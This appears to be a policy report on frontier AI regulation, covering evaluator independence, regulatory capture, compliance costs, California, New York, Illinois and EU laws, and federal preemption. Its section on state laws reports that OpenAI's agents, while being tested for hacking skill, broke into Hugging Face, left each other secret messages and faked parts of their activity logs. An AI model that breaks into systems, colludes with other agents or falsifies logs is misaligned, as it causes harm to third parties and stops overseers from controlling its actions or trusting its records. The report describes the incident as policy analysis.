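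METR says it has never taken money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from frontier developers' employees. But it uses large amounts of free computing from the developers, and acknowledges that this and its access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It has also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some developers' staff and that some of its people have close personal relationships with them.

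METR's published work shows little sign that these ties have made it lenient. METR criticised Anthropic's February report, and it published its finding about Anthropic's speed two weeks before the company's shares began trading. Accenture's conflict of interest looks more serious, because Accenture earns continuing commercial income from the company it is evaluating.

### How to make evaluators more independent

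A ban on every connection between evaluators and developers would exclude many of the best candidates. Robin Bloomfield, a safety specialist who has worked on nuclear power, told NPR that people with the right expertise have probably crossed paths during their careers. Unpaid work is only a partial answer, because it limits the field to organisations with generous donors. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay, under clear rules on conflicts.

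Freedman thinks that, without government oversight, evaluators could "start rubber-stamping stuff" to keep developers' business. The main remedies deal with different parts of this problem.

| Remedy | What it would improve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | No evaluator depends on one client's fees | A few large developers may still supply most of the money |
| Random assignment | A developer cannot pick a lenient evaluator | It needs several qualified evaluators in each field, and new ones take time to learn how a company works |
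| Licensing | The government can exclude unskilled or conflicted evaluators | Officials must know what good work looks like, and strict rules could shrink a small market |
| Government testers | No commercial relationship, and access to classified information | Low salaries and political pressure |
| A waiting period before evaluators join a developer | Evaluators have less reason to please a future employer | Recruitment becomes harder |

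Good evidence supports combining the first two. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

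The repeat measurements probably contributed to that result, and they would be harder to copy for AI. A second inspector can measure the same chimney, but two careful evaluators may disagree about whether a model would try to escape. Random assignment would therefore work best for hacking and biology tests that another team can repeat. Embedded evaluators need months to understand a company, so a fixed term of perhaps two years would be more practical for them.

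Licensing would help more if it also covered security, because evaluators with deep access are targets for theft. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they got no sensitive information. Anthropic's June framework would require evaluators to protect their access in proportion to its sensitivity.

Government testers would be a useful check on private ones, particularly where the evidence is classified. But after what has happened at CAISI, Congress would be wise to give government testers a fixed budget and a duty to publish, and not to make them the only evaluators.

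### Wait for the science, or legislate first

Some people conclude from these gaps that binding rules are premature. NIST, the standards institute that contains CAISI, did not prescribe particular methods in its proposed testing standard because the methods are changing so quickly. In October it was still collecting comments on a draft evaluation framework (NIST, 2026). Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, says researchers haven't worked out how to test even the simplest AI well, and that moving from single models to groups of agents makes the results "a mess". If Congress wrote today's tests into a statute, developers might train their models to pass them, and the public might trust the results too much.

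Others think good evaluation will not develop until a law requires it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that developers "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates, including rules on how extensive evaluations must be, would change this. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that developers still have considerable control over what outsiders can see and which risks they investigate.

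Kokotajlo's argument is stronger when applied to evaluators' working conditions than to their conclusions. SecureBio needed about 16 more business days to examine Astra more thoroughly, not a scientific breakthrough. Congress could already require enough time, access to internal models, freedom to publish and disclosure of conflicts of interest, and a court could easily establish whether a developer had complied. Fines based on a model's risk score should wait until different evaluators can get similar scores for the same model.

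Congress cannot wait for mature measurements before creating a power to block models, because a dangerous model may arrive first. It could let officials block a model based on a specific test result, such as a dangerous ability or a failed safeguard, if a second team could reproduce that result within days. The second team should also run the test on models already on sale, to check whether the danger is new.

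## Whether a law backed by the largest developers would shut out competitors

Outside audits, evaluations and safety reports cost money, and the largest developers can afford them far more easily than smaller rivals. Opponents of regulation suspect that this is why OpenAI and Anthropic want a law. The main proposals would probably keep out few start-ups, because most are far below the thresholds. Developers of open-weight models face a greater risk, since a power to block dangerous models could stop them from releasing a model that a closed rival could still sell.

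### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the firms it ought to restrain. Critics expect a law backed by the largest developers to lead to it in several ways. A safety report takes about as much work for a developer with a thousand customers as for one with a hundred million, so the smaller company pays far more per customer. If models need approval, a start-up with one product may earn nothing while it waits. An agency short of experts will probably ask the leading developers how to test models, and could end up requiring whatever they already do.

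David Sacks, who chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, has made this charge for more than a year. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said its lobbying threatened American start-ups. According to Freedom Bunker, he said in August 2026 that a FINRA for AI would become "pure regulatory capture" and likened it to the queue at the Department of Motor Vehicles.

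In September, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, Sacks told him and Altman to "go ahead", according to Townhall (2026). Sacks wrote that their companies had a duopoly at the frontier, so they could slow down without anyone's permission. He said they also had a commercial reason to do so, since a damaging cyberattack could expose them to huge product liability claims. If they insisted on their preferred rules first, he argued, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

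When Amodei outlined legislation on 30 November, Sacks replied that the regulatory capture "could not be more obvious". He said that Amodei's words differed from what Anthropic's lobbyists had been asking for. That is hard to reconcile with his complaint in August that Amodei wanted an agency to approve every model. The bill Anthropic circulated in October had no approval process and let only a court stop a model. A weak law that overrode state laws might still suit Anthropic, but it would not create the approval queue that Sacks had warned about.

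Sacks also accused the companies of wanting a regulator's approval to replace product liability. Under Anthropic's June framework, however, a developer that complied with federal rules would get no immunity, safe harbour or presumption against liability under state law.

Some start-up investors think the government has wanted a cartel for years. PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) reports that Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests heavily in AI, says Biden officials told him AI would be "a game of two or three big companies working closely with the government" and told him not to fund AI start-ups. This is one man's recollection, partly in paraphrase, of what a previous administration said. It explains why investors are suspicious, but it is little evidence about the current bills, which do not cap the number of developers.

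Some supporters of strict regulation share part of the suspicion. Karpf thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would make its rivals adopt tests and audits it already has. Karpf wants tougher enforcement by people outside the industry, whereas Sacks wants the government to leave the pace of development to the companies.

### What happened to the airlines

The economist George Stigler gave the theory its best-known form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). A government can do things for an industry that the industry cannot do for itself, such as keeping out new competitors. Each existing firm may gain millions from a rule that keeps competitors out, so it has reason to hire lobbyists and support friendly politicians. But each customer may lose only a few dollars, too little to justify learning about the rule. Stigler concluded that industries generally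 acquire their own regulation, and that it operates mainly for their benefit.

American airlines are a well-documented example. From 1938 the federal government decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. A newcomer had to show that the public needed its service, and existing airlines could object. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which ran this system, approved no new trunk carrier in 40 years, as Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) points out. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications to enter the scheduled domestic market and granted none. Pacific Southwest Airlines, which avoided the board's control by flying only within California, charged roughly half as much as interstate airlines did on similar routes.

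The board decided whether the market had room for another airline. Under most of the AI proposals, a regulator would judge only whether a model is dangerous, which is closer to the work of the Federal Aviation Administration. When Congress abolished the economic controls in 1978, over the objections of most large airlines, the FAA kept its safety rules and many new airlines still entered the market. But Boeing and Airbus dominate the manufacture of large aircraft, and the cost of certifying a new plane is one of the things that deter newcomers.

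One test in the FRONTIER Act could work a little like the airline board's. An independent verification organization would weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk. If it counted only benefits that existing models did not already provide, a newcomer's model could fail even though a similar, earlier model had passed. The danger is small for now because the test applies only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue over three years.

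Stigler's theory also assumes that those who lose from a rule are too scattered to fight it. In AI, they include Andreessen Horowitz and other wealthy investors, who have organised effectively.

### Whom the thresholds would spare

Anthropic usually answers the charge by saying that the laws it supports exempt smaller developers. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act say much the same. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said in a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office that the act covered a "handful of companies" and not start-ups. Townhall objects that Anthropic would clear a threshold based on model size and start-ups would not. But the duties would fall on developers that clear the threshold, so a start-up below it would have an advantage.

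The exemptions are uneven, though, as two invented companies show. Both have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, so they pass the compute thresholds in the FRONTIER Act and in Anthropic's framework. Alder, a laboratory that has only just begun to sell anything, has earned $40 million in total over the past three years and spends $2 billion a year on AI development. Birch has earned $200 million and spent $500 million in each of those years.

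| Company | What it would owe under the FRONTIER Act | What it would owe under Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | A public report on each new or substantially modified model; incident reports within 72 hours | A safety framework with yearly certification; system cards; risk reports every six months; an independent evaluator; a security programme with regular penetration tests; whistleblower channels; incident reports within 15 days |
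| Birch | Everything Alder owes, plus a safety framework, a yearly outside audit, regular summaries of risks from internal use, registration and a fee | Nothing |

The results differ because the two proposals apply their revenue and spending tests differently. Under the bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a developer would have to pass both tests, based on its totals over 36 months. Birch is in the large tier, with $600 million in revenue and $1.5 billion in spending. Alder is not, because it has spent $6 billion but misses the revenue test by $10 million. Anthropic's proposal would look at one year at a time and require a developer to pass only one of its two tests. Alder passes on spending, while Birch falls short on both.

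Alder's exemption from the large tier would not last long. If it earned $40 million every year, its three-year total would be $120 million and it would have the same duties as Birch. Once the Act's duties were in force, a developer would have 90 days after first qualifying as large to publish a framework, hire an auditor and register.

Anthropic's framework puts the full set of duties on Alder, the kind of rich newcomer that could threaten Anthropic's business, and none on Birch. This may look self-serving, but there is a good safety reason for it. A laboratory that spends $2 billion a year on research can build a dangerous model before it has any customers. It can also afford an evaluator.

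The FRONTIER Act's lightest duties apply to any company above the compute threshold, however small. At recent prices, renting the chips for a training run of 10^26 operations probably costs about $100 million, so these duties affect few start-ups today, but they will affect more as computing gets cheaper. To allow for that, the bill requires officials to review the thresholds at least every two years. Officials can raise the thresholds but not lower them, so the largest developers could not lobby them to bring smaller rivals within the law.

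The developers also point out that the rules would bind them first. Anthropic expected $10.9 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026 alone, according to R&D World, so it would almost certainly be in the Act's top tier from the start. But a company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its rivals more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs, and whether it would happen here depends on how large the costs are.

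### What compliance might cost

Good estimates of the compliance burden are scarce. The closest is for a rule the Commerce Department proposed in 2024, which would have required developers of advanced models to answer a quarterly survey. The department expected the survey to take a total of 5,000 hours a year across up to 15 companies. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divides the total by 15 to get about 333 hours per company. With only five companies, it would be 1,000 hours each.

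Trade groups said 5,000 hours was much too low. The chief executive of a cryptocurrency payments company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. Rinehart then asked three language models to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours needed in the first year. ChatGPT estimated 280, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. Rinehart himself calls these estimates "heroic". They are weak evidence, because the highest is about four times the lowest and none comes from experience running a compliance department.

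Even Claude's figure would come to only about $115,000 at the hourly wage for lawyers that Rinehart uses elsewhere. But the 2024 rule did not require audits or outside evaluators, which would probably be the expensive part of a new law.

European figures look more alarming, but one of them is a poor guide to what a frontier developer would pay. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites an estimate that complying with the EU AI Act could account for up to 17% of the cost of an AI system, and another that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system. The 17% estimate dates from 2021, before the Act had any rules for general-purpose models.

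As a rough example, if a safety framework, audits and reports required the equivalent of 20 full-time specialists at $500,000 each, compliance would cost $10 million a year. That is 2% of Birch's spending, 0.5% of Alder's and 0.05% of a leader's $20 billion budget. The critics are right that the burden falls more heavily on smaller companies, since Birch would spend 40 times as large a share of its budget as the leader. But 2% is unlikely to drive Birch out of business. Without the exemption, a start-up with a $20 million budget would have to spend half of it on compliance.

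Delay could harm a small company much more than paperwork would. The FRONTIER Act would not create a queue, and OpenAI's blueprint sets a deadline for CAISI's tests. The objection is strongest against the compulsory stage of Hassabis's plan and Brad Smith's idea of government sign-off, neither of which has a deadline. If Congress adopted either, it could protect newcomers by setting a deadline and by stopping testers from testing the largest developers' models first.

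### Whether the developers could slow down unaided

Sacks is right that any developer can slow down by itself, but it would lose ground to its rivals. Townhall puts the best open models only about four months behind the best closed ones. If that is correct, a leading closed-model developer that paused alone for four months would lose its lead over open models.

Rivals could avoid this by slowing down together, but that might break the law. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better products could easily be one. Sacks wrote, "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel." In the same post he told the two companies that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it", but such an agreement could raise the same antitrust problem.

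Good intentions might not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competitive bidding. The society argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Developers could probably agree on how to test a model without much legal risk, but an agreement on when to train the next one would be far riskier.

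The American Conservative sees the "narrow waiver" that Amodei wants for safety discussions as permission to form a cartel. It argues that a shared slowdown would let unprofitable companies spend less without fear that more aggressive rivals would overtake them. That is a real conflict of interest, since Townhall reports that OpenAI is on track to lose about $14 billion this year.

Another reason to keep any waiver narrow is that an agreement among competitors to go slowly on technology can harm the public. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring for years to delay pollution controls. They settled without admitting it. A waiver for AI should therefore exclude prices and customers, require a government official to attend discussions, and expire after a fixed period.

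A statute would remove much of the need for a waiver. If Congress required every frontier developer to wait 60 days before using a new model in research, they could all comply without making any agreement with competitors. A rule that held back only the leaders would also help the companies behind them catch up, which a cartel would have little reason to want. The rule would protect the leaders from being overtaken only if it also bound challengers once they reached the frontier, as Amodei's would.

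### Open-weight models

Under the FRONTIER Act, making a model's weights available for others to use or copy counts as deploying it. A developer that released the weights of a model it had previously kept private would generally have to publish a new report. These requirements would not make open release much harder.

The standard for blocking a model could matter far more. Anthropic's framework would allow action against a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards. The developer of a closed model can filter requests and ban suspicious users, but people who download an open model can remove its safeguards, so a careful evaluator would give those safeguards little weight. An open model might therefore fail the standard even if a closed model that was equally good at helping someone make a pathogen passed.

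If only closed developers could meet the law's requirements for models above some level of ability, the law would favour Anthropic and OpenAI, even if nobody intended it to. At present, customers who wait a few months can get an open model nearly as good as the best closed ones, often at a much lower price. Under such a law, closed developers would have the market above that level to themselves. The restriction could still be right, because nobody can recall a downloaded model. An open developer might also be able to comply by leaving dangerous biological data out of its training, which would make no difference to most customers.

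Hacking is a harder case, because the same skill serves attackers and defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face wanted AI to help it decode the attack. Claude's safeguards got in the way, so it used GLM, an open Chinese model, according to The American Conservative. Lehane says a federal law should not entrench incumbents, but he does not say what should happen when an open model is good enough at hacking to fail a safety test that a filtered model would pass.

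The FRONTIER Act also leaves some doubt about whether it covers start-ups that adapt other companies' open models. It counts both the original training run and later fine-tuning towards its threshold of 10^26 operations. If a small company downloaded a very large model and fine-tuned it, someone could argue that the company had become a frontier developer and owed reports on the result. A better reading is that a company must have used that much computing itself, but Congress could remove the doubt by saying so.

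Chinese developers complicate the capture argument. The Act's wording covers foreign commerce, so it could apply to a Chinese company that sells access to Americans. But it would be difficult to collect a fine from a company with no American assets, and its published weights would remain online. Strict American rules might therefore push some customers towards Chinese models and away from the companies said to have written the rules. Sacks predicts both that China would win and that the incumbents would capture the regulator. Both could happen to some extent, but the more customers the incumbents lost to Chinese developers, the less they would gain from protection at home.

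In *An open letter to David Sacks*, Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the big AI developers, replies that China is closing the gap for reasons other than American over-regulation. He must be mostly right so far, since Congress has never passed a general AI safety statute. But he is discussing progress China has already made, which does not show what a strict law would do in future.

### The money in the midterm elections

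Two political networks led the fight over AI in the 2026 elections. One of them, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with backing from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and had $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry, Fortune (2025) reported. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $12.5 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). The network wants light federal rules and opposes a patchwork of state laws.

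On the other side, Public First supports stricter regulation. Anthropic gave Public First's advocacy organisation, Public First Action, $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Together, these donations made up half of the $80 million the organisation had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Anthropic (2026) says its donations were for public education and policy work and cannot be used to influence a candidate's election. Even so, paying for a group's policy work can free other donors' money for campaigns.

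Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Voters elected 10 of the 17 congressional candidates Public First backed and at least 41 of Leading the Future's 48. Leading the Future's higher win rate partly reflects its support for many candidates in safe seats. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* cites a CNBC count of election filings up to 20 October, which gives lower totals of about $34 million for Leading the Future and $39 million for groups that want stronger safeguards.

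The most expensive clash was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $8.3 million against Alex Bores, who wrote the state's frontier AI law, and a committee backed by Anthropic spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost 39% to 35%. But two candidates backed by Public First won House seats in November. They were Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law.

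Spending on candidates may have given both sides less certainty about policy than they wanted. Leading the Future supported Jay Obernolte in his June primary and praised him as a legislative champion, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026). Seven weeks later he introduced the FRONTIER Act. The group also spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that its funders oppose.

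OpenAI's position is less clear. It says it has given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, but the head of Build American AI, an advocacy group funded through Leading the Future, said in May that OpenAI was one of his four funders. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that OpenAI and Leading the Future both deny this. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that seven employees gave more than $215,000 to a super PAC that favours tighter safety rules. After the Bores race, Brockman backed out of a second $25 million donation to Leading the Future amid protests from staff.

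Brockman's giving weakens the simplest version of the capture argument. If strict rules would protect OpenAI from competition, its president had little reason to spend $25 million helping opponents of those rules. He may want a single light federal law, which could also suit a large company, but accusing him of that is different from accusing him of wanting an "FDA for AI".

Anthropic's spending matches its public statements, but a company that wanted to burden its competitors might have spent the money the same way. Its proposals on issues where safety and its commercial interests conflict are better evidence of its motives. In June it suggested that officials assign evaluators at random, but its October draft let each developer choose its own. Anthropic has promised new requirements, and whether they limit that choice will be further evidence.

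## The laws already in force, and whether a federal law should override the states

Frontier developers already have legal duties in California and the European Union, and New York and Illinois will add more on 1 January 2027. These laws provide some evidence of how binding rules affect developers, but most are too new to provide much. A federal law could end the state duties, and most proposals for one would do so at least in part.

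### California's two attempts

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Lima-Strong's *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (2025) explains that the original bill would have required developers to test their most powerful models before release and determine that they lacked hazardous capabilities. The version that reached Governor Gavin Newsom required outside audits, a kill switch and clearer liability for harm, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). It would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. CSIS reports that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have considered the bill too burdensome at the time.

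Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, writing that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". He then convened a group of experts, whose report shaped Wiener's next bill, SB 53. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, although it too covers only very large models. The main difference is that SB 1047 would have controlled what developers did, while SB 53 mostly requires them to disclose it.

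Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report when releasing it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A smaller developer's report need only give basic facts, such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also:

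- publish a safety framework and follow it;
- summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in each model's report;
- send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

A developer can weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Only large developers face the law's fines for failing to report an incident. Theft of a model's weights counts as an incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer would not have to tell California that a foreign intelligence service had copied its frontier model if no one was hurt. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee says late amendments narrowed several kinds of incident to those that cause harm.

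The amendments also narrowed whistleblower protections to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* points out that this excludes most people who work for AI companies. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law to report violations, but a software engineer who noticed a danger that broke no law would have much less protection.

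Developers were friendlier to SB 53 than to SB 1047. OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047 and Elon Musk supported it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). Google also raised objections, while Anthropic cautiously favoured the revised version of SB 1047. Anthropic then endorsed SB 53, but OpenAI wanted its existing commitments to count as compliance. After Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI said it was encouraged and Meta called the law a constructive step, as Jacobs reports in *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols*. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz still objected that the law could slow innovation and help the largest companies.

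A company's praise for a law it can no longer stop is weak evidence of support. But in August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to breach other organisations' security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Newsom went further in September, telling state agencies to recommend ways to require a kill switch, outside evaluators and reports on a wider range of incidents. Some of these ideas were in the bill he had vetoed.

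### New York and Illinois

In June 2025, the New York legislature passed the RAISE Act, a much stronger bill than SB 53. The original version required yearly audits, banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. After lobbying by the technology industry, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed to scale it back, as Ha reports in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (2025). She signed the original in December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it.

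The March 2026 amendments removed the audits, the release ban and the special protection for whistleblowers, and cut the maximum fines by 90%, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). But a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules, including further reporting requirements, without new legislation, which California's regulator cannot do. A new research centre at Binghamton University will help the office review companies' frameworks and evaluate advanced AI systems, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. In November the state attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit (National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*).

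Illinois's SB 315 requires the annual third-party audit that New York had dropped. Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the bill, while trade groups worried about liability and open-source work. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. This might prevent Accenture from auditing Anthropic, because the two have a joint business, but the Act does not define "financial interest." The auditor checks whether the developer has met the Act's requirements, including following its own framework, but does not have to judge whether the framework is good enough. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but state officials receive only a redacted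 audit report, so they may have trouble telling whether a redaction hides a serious problem.

All three laws use the same compute threshold, revenue threshold and definition of catastrophic risk. The table lists their main differences and draws partly on Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
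|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Time to report an imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Registration of large developers | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
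| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### What the state laws have changed so far

Only California's law, SB 53, has been in force long enough to have had any effect, and the summer's breaches were its first serious test. The law's disclosure rules did not apply when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cites Politico.

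That reading of the law may be too generous to OpenAI. Nobody was hurt, but SB 53 has the same provision on deception as Anthropic's June framework. Mission Local, citing METR, reported that the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, not their honesty. The state could reasonably argue that OpenAI had to report the breach, but it would still have to show that the deception increased the risk of a catastrophe.

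Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the breach. He is probably right, because the bill would have counted a model acting on its own as an incident if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even without an injury.

California sued OpenAI over the breach on 16 November 2026. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, accused the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Both grounds are much older than SB 53 and apply to businesses of every kind. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major developer had identified.

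Bonta wants $2,500 for each violation, Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports. He also mentioned 80 known incidents. If a court treated each as one violation, the total would be only $200,000, though it might count violations differently. The order he wants, which would force OpenAI to monitor its models and test them securely, would matter far more to the company. He said OpenAI had not answered the state's detailed questions about other attacks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). SB 53 gives the state regular summaries of a developer's risks, but the state evidently still needed to ask those questions.

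It is hard to tell whether developers have reported anything under SB 53, because incident reports are exempt from public records requests and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. The state does not appear to have fined anyone under the law, and no developer seems to have withheld a model because of it.

SB 53 may have influenced developers less visibly. Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with it, and OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra in August after the model reached a safety threshold, according to Fortune (2026). Because California requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, ignoring such a threshold could now be illegal. But the leading developers had frameworks before the law existed, and OpenAI had just suffered a major breach, so it might well have paused without the law.

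### The European Union's law

The EU AI Act has stricter rules and much larger penalties. Developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^23 operations must provide technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. The Act describes these duties only broadly, so a voluntary code of practice sets out detailed ways to meet them.

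OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The Act still applies to Meta, so it has to show in some other way that it complies.

The code requires outside evaluation unless a model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer cannot find suitable evaluators. Evaluators are scarce, so many developers could qualify for the second exception. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two, according to CSIS. The five-day limit might have applied to the Hugging Face breach, because one of the models involved, GPT-5.6, was already on sale.

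These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic brought in revenue for a full year at the rate it expected for the second quarter of 2026, 3% would be about $1.3 billion, compared with California's $1 million per violation. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which none of the three state laws allows. It has had these powers for only four months, so it is too early to judge how it will use them.

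The delays that EU lawmakers negotiated in 2026 mainly concerned other parts of the Act. The Commission had proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and lending, from August 2026 until as late as December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Its proposal left the main duties on frontier models in place. Developers who say Europe has abandoned its AI law are therefore referring mostly to rules that apply to other companies.

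There is little evidence that the frontier duties have kept models out of Europe. Meta withheld some Llama models from the EU in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation, but it did so before the duties began, and its main dispute was over data protection. Some evidence also suggests that the largest developers can tolerate the rules. CSIS cites Oxford researchers who found that companies' own safety frameworks already matched much of the code. CSIS thinks the frameworks and the laws developed together, with many of the same people advising on both, so the similarity does not prove that the law changed what companies do.

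### The December 2025 order against state laws

Trump signed an order on 11 December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. The order created a task force to sue states and proposed restricting federal funds for those with "onerous" laws. The Federal Communications Commission had suggested in September that it might override state AI laws through its own regulations. California and other states objected in a joint letter (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025).

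The order has not stopped any of the three frontier laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, SB 53 took effect on schedule in January, and Illinois passed its law the following summer. The Justice Department's suit over Colorado's AI Act produced no ruling before Colorado replaced the law, so it did not establish whether the federal government could defeat a frontier safety law without Congress.

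The order also led to the White House's request in March 2026 for a law overriding state rules. Congress has not passed one.

### What each federal proposal would end

The FRONTIER Act would forbid states from imposing requirements on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the Act is meant to override. However, it also describes the forbidden requirements as "new substantive obligations", which could suggest that existing laws would survive.

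| Proposal | State duties that would end | What states would keep |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Safety frameworks, model reports, incident reports and Illinois's audits | General laws, child protection, rules on how people use AI, and probably whistleblower protection |
| Trahan's November outline | None that are stronger than the federal law | Stronger laws |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Probably almost everything in the three laws, once a federal framework is in place | Laws on other subjects, such as child protection and data centers |
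| Anthropic's June framework | None unless Congress matches the framework's strongest measures | Everything until then; developers would get no immunity from state liability law |
| Anthropic's October draft | Public risk disclosure, incident reports and Illinois's audits | Child protection, whistleblower protection and liability claims |

OpenAI's approach to preemption is the broadest because it depends on the risk a state law addresses. It could override a state law protecting employees who warned of a bioweapon danger, since that law might be about "the same frontier safety risks". OpenAI would replace the state law with federal protection. The FRONTIER Act would provide no such replacement, so it matters a great deal that its list of subjects states may not regulate seems to leave out whistleblower protection.

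The proposals would also affect lawsuits differently. California's case against OpenAI could probably continue under the FRONTIER Act, which preserves laws that apply to everyone. Anthropic's October draft limits state courts, and OpenAI could use that limit to resist an order that halted its testing, though perhaps not one that required better monitoring. Anthropic has promised to rewrite its preemption clause.

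### One standard or several

Supporters of preemption say conflicting state laws will slow American developers down. In its 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI warned of 1,000 bills in state legislatures and asked readers to imagine trying to win the Space Race under differing state rules. Jacobs reports that Senator Ted Cruz called a patchwork of standards "cataclysmic".

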